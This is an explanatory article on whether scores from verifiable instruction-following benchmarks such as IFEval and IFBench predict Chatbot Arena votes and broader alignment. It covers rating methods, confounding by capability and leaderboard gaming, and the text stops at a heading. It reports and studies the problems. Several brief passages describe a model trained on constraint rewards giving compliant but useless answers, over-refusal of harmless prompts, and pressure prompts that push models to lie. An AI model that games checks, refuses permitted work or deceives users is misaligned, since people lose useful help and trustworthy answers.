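# Do verifiable instruction-following scores predict user preference and broader alignment?

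## What do constraint checks, preference rankings and safety tests measure?

People who use language models such as ChatGPT and Claude often specify the form of an answer as well as its subject. They may ask for fewer than 200 words, a reply in Hindi, or no commas. A short computer program can check whether an answer follows these instructions, though it can't easily tell whether a poem is funny. Instructions that such a program can check are called verifiable constraints. Several benchmarks (fixed sets of test prompts) report the share of these constraints that a model satisfies, which is its constraint score. Developers publish this score alongside measures of quality that take more work to produce, such as rankings based on people's votes and tests of safe behaviour. Whether the constraint score can substitute for those rankings and tests depends first on what each one measures.

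### Scoring an answer by program

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known benchmark of this kind. Its 541 prompts use 25 types of constraint, covering features such as keywords, length, language, letter case, punctuation and layout. The team added one to three constraints to each basic request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then edited the prompts by hand.

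One of the prompts is a riddle that asks for something a person can catch but not throw, and something a person can throw but not catch. The whole reply must be under 20 words and contain a title in double angle brackets. Answer A, an invented example, has ten words including the title: `<<Riddle>> You can catch a cold and throw a party.` Answer B, also invented, has 22 words on three lines. The first is "Sure, here is the answer to your riddle, with a title as you asked:", the second is the title `<<Catch and Throw>>`, and the third is "A cold and a party."

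| | Under 20 words | Title | Prompt-level accuracy | Constraint-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, strict | met | met | 100% | 100% |
| Answer B, strict | missed | met | 0% | 50% |
| Answer B, loose | met | met | 100% | 100% |

Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which a model meets every constraint, so answer B fails because it misses one. Constraint-level accuracy is the share of all constraints met, so B gets half credit. The difference between the two measures grows with the number of constraints per prompt. For example, a model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently, meets all of them on only 73% of prompts with three constraints.

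Strict scoring checks the answer as written. Loose scoring also checks copies with the bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed, and it gives credit if any version passes. This is meant to avoid penalizing a model for a polite opening. In B's case the leniency is arguably wrong, since the prompt limited the entire reply. Zhou and colleagues warn of this error with word counts, and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

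The same answers can get quite different scores depending on the measure. GPT-4's answers from 2023 scored 76.9% on the harshest of the four measures (prompt-level, strict) and 85.4% on the mildest. Answers from Google's smaller PaLM 2 S scored 43.1% and 59.1%, a difference of 16 points.

A third answer, `<<Riddle>> Bananas.`, would also score 100% on every measure. The programs check the word count and the brackets, but not whether the riddle's solution is right.

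IFBench is a newer, harder benchmark with a similar design to IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote 58 new constraint types, such as keeping two declarative sentences for every question, to test whether models had learned to follow constraints in general or only IFEval's 25. Leading models scored far lower on the new constraints. The benchmark's 300 prompts combine these constraints with unreleased requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. Some tests give the request and its constraints in one message, while others ask the model to revise an earlier answer to meet a constraint. Like IFEval, IFBench has strict and loose scoring.

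### Turning votes into a rating

User preference is usually measured with Chatbot Arena, a public website that began as a Berkeley research project. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena, according to its renaming announcement. As *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes, a visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors get no scoring criteria, so their votes can reflect correctness, tone, length, layout or any mixture of these. Arena (2026) reports that its text leaderboard covered 427 models and drew on 9.2 million votes by 22 November 2026.

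Arena turns these pairwise votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. Each model has a strength ξ, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

The fitting procedure picks the strengths that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Leaderboards then stretch the strengths onto a friendlier scale, on which the same formula becomes

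$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

With a gap of 100 points, the denominator is 1 + 10^(−0.25), or about 1.56, so the higher-rated model should win 64% of the votes between the two. With a gap of 10 points, it should win 51.4%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that the method assumes an unbiased sample of contests and transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A ranks above C even if A and C were never compared. The method also gives each model a single score. If a model writes good poems and bad code, its score is an average that depends on how often visitors ask for poems.

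People also tend to vote for long, heavily formatted answers. To separate this from content, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the formula: the answers' length and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature *f* enters as a relative difference,

$$z = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}, \qquad P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma^{\top} z\right)$$

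where σ is the same S-shaped function as before and γ holds one weight per feature. Dividing by the sum makes a difference of 20 tokens (word fragments) large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens and trivial between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates the weights and the strengths together, and the strengths that come out are ratings with style control.

Length had a much larger effect than any formatting feature. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study that borrows Arena's rating method, lists the weights Arena published in 2024 as 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for any formatting feature. A length advantage of one standard deviation therefore raises a response's chance of winning an otherwise even contest to about 56%. Adjusting for length and formatting changed the leaderboard order, with GPT-4o-mini falling below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5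 Sonnet rising. Arena has shown the adjusted leaderboard by default since May 2025.

Style control is based on observed votes, not an experiment, which its inventors acknowledge is a weakness. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and may also be better, and the regression can attribute some of that real quality to style. This matters for constraint scores because many verifiable constraints concern length, bullet points, headings and bold text. Adjusting ratings for style can therefore change how they compare with constraint scores.

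### Language models as judges

Votes take time and money to collect, so researchers often use a language model, called an LLM judge, to choose the better answer. AlpacaEval is the standard example. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the tested model and a fixed baseline model both answer 805 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. For each prompt, the judge gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and a model compared with itself gets 50%.

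The win rate was easy to game because the judge favored longer answers. When the researchers told the baseline model to be concise, its win rate against its own ordinary answers dropped to 22.9%; when they told it to give as much detail as possible, the rate rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they used a method similar to style control. They fitted a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt, then set the length term to zero and recomputed the win rate. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. After the correction, the win rates for the concise, ordinary and detailed answers ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The concise answers still scored lower, either because some length bias remains or because they left out content, and we can't tell which from the win rate alone.

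*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with 500 difficult prompts drawn from Chatbot Arena. A judge compares each answer with a baseline's, with the two presented in both orders.

### What safety tests score

A model does well on IFEval by doing what the prompt asks, but in safety tests the right response is often to decline. StrongREJECT, for instance, consists of 313 harmful requests. Its score measures harmful compliance, or how much useful help the model gives, so lower is better.

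A model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so some tests also measure how often models refuse harmless prompts. FORTRESS pairs 500 adversarial prompts with 500 harmless ones. Huang and colleagues tested ten assistants trained from one model. The assistant with the lowest risk score also refused 22.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% for the version NVIDIA had trained itself.

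Testing honesty requires a different design, because a false statement may be a lie or a mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) first elicits what a model believes and then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure, so a model that is sincerely wrong counts as inaccurate but not dishonest. Larger models were more accurate on the benchmark but no more honest. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure prompt. In one, hidden instructions supply the facts and encourage the model to tell the user something else. In another, the model must continue a draft that already contains falsehoods.

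Several of these pressures are instructions, so a model that always obeyed would fail the test. If its reply were a lie of the right length, it would still pass a word-count check.

### Training on votes and on checks

Developers also use people's comparisons and checking programs to train models. A reward model learns from such comparisons to score any answer as a person might, and developers then train the assistant to earn high scores. They usually fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula too, comparing two answers instead of two chatbots. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cautions that this is less straightforward than rating chatbots, which requires only one strength per model, because a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared.

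Preference optimization trains the assistant on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Its most common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model. In constraint training, the model produces answers, programs check them against the verifiable constraints, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that pass more likely. When a prompt had several constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues added up a weighted reward for each. They also used their programs to make DPO pairs in which the "better" answer met every constraint and the "worse" one missed at least one, so preference optimization can run without human preference judgments.

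### Three senses of "predict"

Researchers usually express agreement between two rankings as a rank correlation, Spearman's ρ. For *n* models without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders −1. Four models in the same order except that the top two have changed places give 0.8.

Spearman's ρ doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between models. Li and colleagues note in their work on Arena-Hard that if one benchmark gives the better of two models a 60% chance of winning and another gives it 90%, ρ can be the same for both. This is a problem at the top of a leaderboard, where scores are close. Arena's top ten models in November 2026 scored between 1,501 and 1,527 points, a gap at which the first should beat the tenth in about 54% of votes. For this reason, Arena now gives each model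 a range of possible ranks along with its place, and counts models with overlapping ranges as tied. Small samples also add noise. With ten models, a correlation between about −0.65 and 0.65 could easily be due to chance.

"Constraint scores predict preference" can be a claim about released models. Testing it means computing the correlation ρ between constraint scores and preference ratings across a few dozen models. These models differ in almost every way, including size, training data, budget and age.

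It can also be a claim about assistants trained in different ways from one base model, a network that has learned to continue text but hasn't been trained as an assistant. In *RSI Arena*, ten AI agents each trained the same NVIDIA base model in their own way, and the researchers collected benchmark scores, including IFBench, and blind votes for all ten resulting models. The models share the same size and original training data, so these cannot explain why one outranks another.

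The claim can also be about two answers to the same prompt, one that meets the constraint and one that doesn't. A person or a reward model picks one answer from each pair. The result is the percentage of pairs in which they pick the answer that meets the constraint, not a ranking of models.

A constraint score can rank two models in the order voters prefer without predicting which of a single model's answers they prefer. Suppose a small model meets 60% of constraints and a large one 90%, and voters favour the large one because it gets its facts right. The constraint score puts the models in the right order, but voters may not care about constraints at all. Among the small model's own answers, those that keep to the word limit may win no more often than those that exceed it.

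Conversely, compliance can matter a great deal to voters and still have no effect on which model ranks higher. Suppose voters always prefer the compliant answer, and two leading models each meet the constraint 95% of the time, with independent misses. Exactly one model then complies on 9.5% of prompts, and each model wins equally many of those comparisons, so the wins cancel out.

Training can also change how a model gets its score. Among released models, a high constraint score may be a by-product of general competence. If a developer rewards only compliance, the model may instead produce more answers like `<<Riddle>> Bananas.`, which would raise its score but please users less. A correlation among released models is not evidence against this if none of them were trained that way.

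## Do models that satisfy more constraints rank higher with human voters?

Among models released up to early 2025, those that satisfied more constraints generally ranked higher with voters. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compared the benchmark scores of 23 models with their style-controlled Chatbot Arena rankings on 18 April 2025. The models ranged from Tulu 2 70B, an open model in 119th place, to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 10th.

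The study was about AlignEval, a benchmark the researchers built to test how well a model judges other models' answers. They compared it with several other benchmarks, including IFEval, and also averaged each model's rank on IFEval with its rank on another benchmark.

| Benchmark | ρ with Arena ranks | ρ after averaging with IFEval (loose) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, loose | 0.919 | – |
| IFEval, strict | 0.880 | 0.911 |
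| GPT-4o judging Arena-Hard answers | 0.911 | 0.958 |
| Arena-Hard, standard judge | 0.905 | 0.946 |
| AlignEval, Claude version | 0.885 | 0.946 |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 0.761 | 0.891 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.925 |

IFEval with loose scoring matched voters' preferences more closely than any other single benchmark in the study. Its correlation with Arena ranks was about 0.89 without style control, so the result doesn't depend on that adjustment. IFEval also needs no judge, whereas Arena-Hard cost about $20 per model in judging fees.

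The top few figures are too close to rank. With 23 models, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.81 to 0.97 around IFEval's 0.919. That interval is too narrow, because the approximation treats the models as independent and six of them are versions of Meta's Llama. Loose scoring may have done better than strict scoring because it allows a polite opening line that voters don't mind, but a gap of 0.04 could also be noise.

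Averaging helps because IFEval and the LLM judges make different mistakes. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest IFEval score of all 23 models and came 11th on Arena-Hard. The average of those two ranks is 6, and voters ranked it tied for sixth. Combining IFEval with length-controlled AlpacaEval, though, reached 0.925, hardly more than the 0.919 for IFEval alone, so most of the improvement comes from IFEval's own accuracy.

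Llama 3.3 was also the model whose IFEval result least matched the voters' ranking. It scored 92.2 on IFEval but tied for 37th place in the full Arena ranking with GPT-4o mini, which scored 84.3. All six Llama models placed at least slightly higher on IFEval than with voters, while both Claude models and both GPT-4o models placed lower. For example, Llama 3.1 70B narrowly beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on IFEval, but voters ranked it 56th, GPT-4o 17th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 18th. This suggests that something in how each developer trains its models can make IFEval scores and voter rankings diverge.

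### Why the agreement weakens among the best models

The results below are new calculations of ρ from the scores in the study's table, not figures from the paper. They show where the agreement comes from, starting with the ten models that voters ranked highest.

| Model | Arena rank | IFEval score | Place among the ten: Arena | Place among the ten: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 | 91.5 | 1 | 2 |
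| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 90.7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 17 | 87.8 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 87.2 | 4 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22 | 89.3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37 | 92.2 | 6.5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37 | 84.3 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 38 | 83.8 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41 | 89.3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51 | 87.3 | 10 | 7 |

Models with equal scores share the average of their places, hence the halves. Squaring the difference between the last two columns and adding up the results gives 97, so

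$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 97}{10 \times 99} \approx 0.41$$

The same calculation for the other groups gives much higher figures.

| Models | IFEval scores | Sum of squared differences | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 | 56.5 to 92.2 | 202 | 0.90 |
| Ten highest in the Arena | 83.8 to 92.2 | 97 | 0.41 |
| Other thirteen | 56.5 to 87.9 | 48 | 0.87 |

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. Benchmark scores and Arena ratings both contain some noise. When two models are 30 points apart on IFEval, an error of two or three points won't change their order. But the ten leading models span only 8.4 points, and six of them lie between 87.2 and 90.7. For a score near 88% on 541 prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives a standard error of about 1.4 points. Another set of similar prompts could easily put those six in a different order.

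LLM judges' scores also correlated much less with voters among these ten models than across the full set. The correlation was 0.34 for Arena-Hard, 0.16 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.55 for GPT-4o as a judge, so IFEval is not unusually bad at separating strong models.

Ten models are also too few to support firm conclusions. Leaving out Llama 3.3 alone raises IFEval's figure from 0.41 to 0.56, and chance could easily produce either number. IFEval may still have some predictive value among leading models, but this study can't establish it.

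The overall figure of 0.90 therefore depends partly on which models the researchers included. They wanted a diverse set, which meant that some comparisons were easy. Gemini 2.0 Flash beats Gemma 2 2B, a far smaller Google model, by 31 points on IFEval and by 100 places in the Arena, as it probably would on almost any test of general ability. Someone choosing between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have learned much less from their constraint scores.

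### Current models

By 22 November 2026, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the study's best model, had dropped to 217th of the 427 models on Arena's leaderboard, but the study's 23 models had kept nearly the same order. Their IFEval scores correlate with their new places at 0.86 to 0.88, depending on which releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the study tested. So the finding has held up for these models, but most people no longer choose between them.

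For newer models, IFBench is the more useful constraint benchmark. The Allen Institute for AI, which created it, published scores in May 2026 from Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company (Ai2, 2026). The bank MUFG reprinted Arena's ranking of 8 April 2026 in *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026). That ranking includes four of the same models, although the versions and reasoning settings may differ slightly.

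| Model | IFBench score | Arena place |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20, reasoning | 82.9% | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.0% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% | 6 |

The two models with the higher constraint scores rank lower with voters. Four models are far too few for a meaningful correlation, but constraint scores and voter rankings don't match for other models either. The leading Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 54.3% to 58.6% on IFBench. Yet Opus 4.7 at its high reasoning setting was 10th in the Arena in November, while Gemini 3 Flash, with an IFBench score about 20 points higher, was 50th.

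The models at the top of IFBench were not near the top of the Arena either. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* lists Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both at 82.9%. In mid-November 2026, the highest-ranked model from Grok's developer, which Arena lists as SpaceXAI, was 40th in the Arena, and the highest-ranked MiniMax model was 106th.

A narrow range of constraint scores can't explain this, since these models span almost 30 points on IFBench. Their Arena ratings are much closer together. Opus 4.7 ranks 40 places above Gemini 3 Flash but leads by only about 30 rating points, so voters should prefer it in only 54% of direct comparisons. A modest advantage in knowledge, tone or writing could outweigh a large disadvantage on constraints that few people ask for. IFBench's constraints are deliberately unusual; one forbids consecutive words from starting with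 the same letter.

Training priorities probably also matter. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that IFBench scores cluster sharply by model family. He attributes this to labs training heavily for coding and tool use, which rarely improves precise instruction following. If so, an IFBench score partly reflects whether a developer chose to work on that skill. The Claude models' low scores also resemble the 2025 pattern, in which both Claude models ranked lower on IFEval than with voters.

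The older study used IFEval and included many weak models, while the 2026 figures come from a harder benchmark and a handful of strong models, so the difference in results doesn't show that the relationship has broken down since 2025. A fair comparison would need IFBench scores for a set of models as varied as the original 23.

### Arena's instruction-following category

Arena also publishes separate ratings for different types of prompt, including one called instruction following. A language model decides which prompts belong in this category, and Arena calculates the ratings from the ordinary votes on those prompts. No program checks whether either answer followed the instructions, so the rating isn't a constraint score.

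Which prompts fall in the instruction-following category depends on the model that labels them. When LMArena replaced Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek V3 as the labeller, the share of prompts in the category fell sharply (LMArena, 2025). The team had tested candidate labellers against four larger models, counting a prompt as instruction following if at least two of the four agreed that it was. DeepSeek V3 was more often right when it put a prompt in the category, but it also missed more prompts that belonged there. Ratings from before and after the change are therefore based on somewhat different prompts.

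The category could still help test whether voters reward compliance. If they do, constraint scores should agree more closely with the category's ratings than with overall ratings. Arena publishes its full rating history by category, with and without style control, so a researcher with IFBench scores for a few dozen models could check. The difference might be small even if voters do care about compliance, because many instructions, such as a request for a warmer tone, are not verifiable constraints.

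### How reliable are Arena's rankings?

A correlation with Arena ranks is only as reliable as the ranks. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the most detailed criticism of them, audited 243 models from 42 developers, using data on two million votes. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which has its own models in the Arena.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes Arena's private testing. Arena let developers enter unreleased versions of a model under other names, see how each one did, and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 such versions in the main arena shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March 2025, and the researchers found none from academic labs.

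Picking the best result inflates a rating even if every version is equally good. Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of one model, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points above the true value. The researchers tried this with two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which got 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models in between.

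Arena replied that the two ratings had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer benefits from that noise when it publishes only the best of many results. Arena argued more convincingly that a published model keeps collecting votes, so the benefit of a lucky start wears off. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as votes accumulate. The researchers had simulated gains of up to 100 points, but Arena said that result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied.

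Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy public since March 2024. But it promised changes, including clearer labels for retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would also mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

Collecting more votes can't remove a real difference between versions of a model. If voters prefer one version because it is chattier, its higher rating accurately records what they like, and Arena considers helping developers find such versions part of its purpose. The rating becomes misleading when the public gets a different model, as happened with Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and should have made this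 clearer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said in an interview quoted by Willison that the released version had no such tuning and ranked lower as a result. In November 2026 the released Llama 4 Maverick ranked 260th. Anyone who compared the released version's constraint score with the original rating would have been using data from two different models.

Developers can also learn from the prompts and votes that their models collect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, so the experiment didn't measure human votes. If the effect carries over to voters, a developer could raise a model's Arena rating without a matching rise in its constraint score.

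The site's design also affects the ratings. Since May 2025, visitors have been able to continue a conversation after voting, with two new models continuing from the previous winner's answer. About 30% of votes in LMArena's 2025 data came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the rating of every Gemini model and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the Arena is not a true gold standard, but used it because they had no better alternative. Errors of 10 or 20 points would have had little effect on their overall result, since the best and worst of their 23 models were more than 80 points apart on the November 2026 scale. At the top of the leaderboard, though, the 17-point gap between the two identical copies of Aya Vision was enough to separate 6th place from 22nd in mid-November 2026. Arena estimated that the model then in 24th place could have belonged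 anywhere from 9th to 50th.

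## Does general capability explain the agreement?

Across a whole school, shoe size and reading ability correlate strongly, although neither affects the other. Older children have bigger feet and also read better. Statisticians call this confounding by age.

General capability may be a similar confounder for language models. Larger, better-trained models tend to do better on nearly every test, including tests of constraints like word limits, and people tend to prefer their answers. Constraint scores and Arena ratings would then agree across a wide range of models even if no voter noticed whether a word limit was met. So we can't tell from the correlation of about 0.9 among 23 released models whether voters care about constraints.

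### How factor analysis works

To find out how much different tests have in common, researchers use factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed for human mental tests. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test, rescale the columns so that every test has the same average and spread, and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. If a single hidden ability lay behind all the scores, each one would have the form

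$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *x* is model *i*'s score on test *j*, and *f* is the model's level of the hidden ability, or factor. The loading λ measures how strongly the test depends on that factor, and *e* is everything specific to the test, including noise. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72.

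Researchers know the correlations but not the loadings, so a program searches for the loadings whose products best match the observed correlations. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in its scores (the differences between models) that the factor accounts for. If the loading is 0.9, the factor accounts for 81% of the variance, and the remaining 19% is specific to the test.

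If one factor leaves too much unexplained, researchers add more. To decide how many to keep, they commonly run the same calculation on random tables of the same size and keep only the factors that explain more than their random counterparts. Researchers name each factor by looking at which tests have high loadings on it, because the calculation doesn't reveal what the factor represents.

### IFBench among ten benchmarks

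Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied this method to Artificial Analysis' scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The comparison with random data supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance. IFBench had the sixth-highest loading of the ten. The last column below is the square of each loading.

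| Benchmark | Main content | Loading | Variance shared with the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 0.943 | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 0.926 | 86% |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 0.922 | 85% |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long documents | 0.875 | 77% |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 0.870 | 76% |
| IFBench | verifiable constraints | 0.861 | 74% |
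| Terminal-Bench | command-line tasks | 0.834 | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge of many subjects | 0.825 | 68% |
| τ-bench | conversations with tool use | 0.818 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | very hard expert questions | 0.768 | 59% |

Multiplying the loadings of IFBench and GPQA Diamond gives an expected correlation of 0.81. Models that are better at following constraints such as avoiding consecutive words with the same first letter therefore also tend to be better at answering graduate-level science questions. Given this, a high correlation between constraint scores and another measure of quality is not very surprising.

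The remaining 26% of IFBench's variance combines noise with whatever is specific to following constraints. This remainder can matter for particular models, such as the leading Claude models, which do well with voters but scored below 60% on IFBench. The 75% also depends on which models are in the table. It would probably be lower among equally strong models, just as IFEval's correlation with votes was lower among them.

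### Is the common factor just size?

The most obvious candidate for the confounder is a model's size, or number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tested this on 4,395 open models. The scores came from 19 kinds of multiple-choice puzzle in the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as spotting sarcasm or tracking shuffled objects. The scoring software took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so formatting didn't affect the scores.

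An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the puzzles' shared variance. Larger models scored higher on this factor, and Kearns concluded that it was a proxy for model size rather than a real ability.

Kearns then built an alternative to ordinary factor analysis, the structured capabilities model. It includes each model's size as a known quantity that influences several hidden abilities, which in turn influence the scores. It also replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, because even a model that guesses gets about 50% on two-option questions and no model can get more than 100%. With both changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. They roughly covered simple counting and parsing, judgments that need common sense, and problems with many steps.

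But the dominant factor also broke up when Kearns fitted the curve without size. The three main factors then explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split as with size. Much of the original factor's dominance therefore seems to have come from fitting straight lines to scores that level off at both ends.

Size also explains about 47% of the variance in the dominant factor (R² = 0.474). In an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which Kearns reviews, size explained 25% of the variance in a similar general factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every score, the average correlation between puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. The structured model predicted scores on left-out puzzles with a lower average error than a rival method, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

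Size is one confounder among several. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ in the amount and quality of their training data, or in how their developers trained them afterwards, and these differences can also affect many tests at once. Comparing constraint scores with votes and adjusting only for size would leave a good deal of confounding in place. Even that adjustment is impossible for most commercial models, because their developers don't disclose the size.

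### Ordinary tests also predict votes

Capability can explain the agreement only if it is related to both votes and constraint scores. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks, none from IFEval or IFBench, and extracted eight factors that they call skills. Thirteen of the models also had Chatbot Arena ratings.

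| Measure | ρ with Arena ratings, 13 models |
|---|---|
| Best single task (HotpotQA) | 0.97 |
| Average of task scores | 0.86 |
| Average of the eight skills | 0.73 |
| General language understanding | 0.70 |
| Specialist knowledge | 0.65 |
| Long-document comprehension | 0.42 |
| Social and ethical judgment | 0.39 |
| Graduate-level reasoning | 0.29 |
| Instruction following and generation | 0.25 |
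| Precision and fidelity | 0.12 |
| Entailment and bias | −0.81 |

A plain average of tasks such as summarizing news and answering medical questions matched voters' preferences nearly as well as IFEval did in the 23-model study. HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles, did even better, though luck probably helped, since it was the best of 44 tasks and was tested on only 13 models. A test can therefore predict votes very well without checking any constraints, but the two studies used different models, so we can't tell from these figures which kind of test predicts votes best.

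The low correlation for instruction following is almost no evidence about constraint scores, and it doesn't show that voters hardly care about instructions. The factor's label is misleading. Maimon and colleagues had language models propose names for the factors and then refined them by hand, but a central task in this one is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. One model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also scored 5.2 standard deviations above the average on this factor, far ahead of the rest. With only 13 models, a correlation of 0.25 is compatible with true values from about −0.35 to 0.7.

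The eight skills that Maimon and colleagues found don't necessarily contradict the single factor behind the ten benchmarks, because the methods differ. Maimon and colleagues required their factors to be uncorrelated, then rotated them so that each depends heavily on a few tasks. This tends to divide any general ability among several factors.

### Removing capability from the correlation

Partial correlation measures how closely two things agree once a third is held fixed. A researcher would predict each model's constraint score from its general capability and note how far the real score lies above or below the prediction. The researcher would then do the same for votes and correlate the two sets of differences. The result is positive if models that do better than predicted on constraints also tend to do better than predicted on votes.

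The calculation needs only the three ordinary correlations between constraint scores (*C*), votes (*V*) and general capability (*G*):

$$r_{CV \cdot G} = \frac{r_{CV} - r_{CG}\, r_{VG}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{CG}^2)(1 - r_{VG}^2)}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that constraint scores and votes correlate at 0.90, and that each correlates with capability at 0.93. Then

$$r_{CV \cdot G} = \frac{0.90 - 0.93 \times 0.93}{1 - 0.93^2} = \frac{0.0351}{0.1351} \approx 0.26$$

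Constraint scores alone account for 81% of the variance in votes (0.90 squared), but for only about 7% of the variance that general capability leaves unexplained.

The answer is very sensitive to how strongly capability correlates with constraint scores and with votes. The table keeps the correlation between constraint scores and votes at 0.90 and changes the other two together.

| Correlation of each with capability | Partial correlation |
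|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 0.93 | 0.26 |
| 0.95 | −0.03 |

The 23-model study reports the 0.90 correlation but not the correlations with capability. Using values from other sources, 0.86 for both IFBench's loading and the average task score's correlation with Arena ratings, would give a partial correlation of about 0.6, a fairly strong link beyond capability. But the three numbers come from different sets of models and partly different benchmarks, and small errors in them could change the result substantially. A reliable estimate needs all three correlations for the same models.

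It also needs a good measure of capability. Suppose the true correlations with capability are 0.93, as in the invented example, but a tenth of the variance in the capability measure is noise. The observed correlations drop to about 0.88, and the partial correlation rises from 0.26 to 0.55, although nothing about the models has changed. Controlling for a noisy measure removes only part of the confounding, and the rest looks like a genuine link.

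Adjusting for general capability can also remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. The general factor behind the ten benchmarks, for instance, partly consists of IFBench itself. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks, including IFEval, and adjusted for each model's base model. Its results suggest that general problem-solving improves instruction following, which in turn improves mathematics. If so, a mathematics score already reflects some instruction following, and adjusting for it would also hide part of the effect. This finding is tentative because Jin and colleagues inferred the causal order from patterns in the scores, without retraining any models to test it.

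### When is a confounded predictor good enough?

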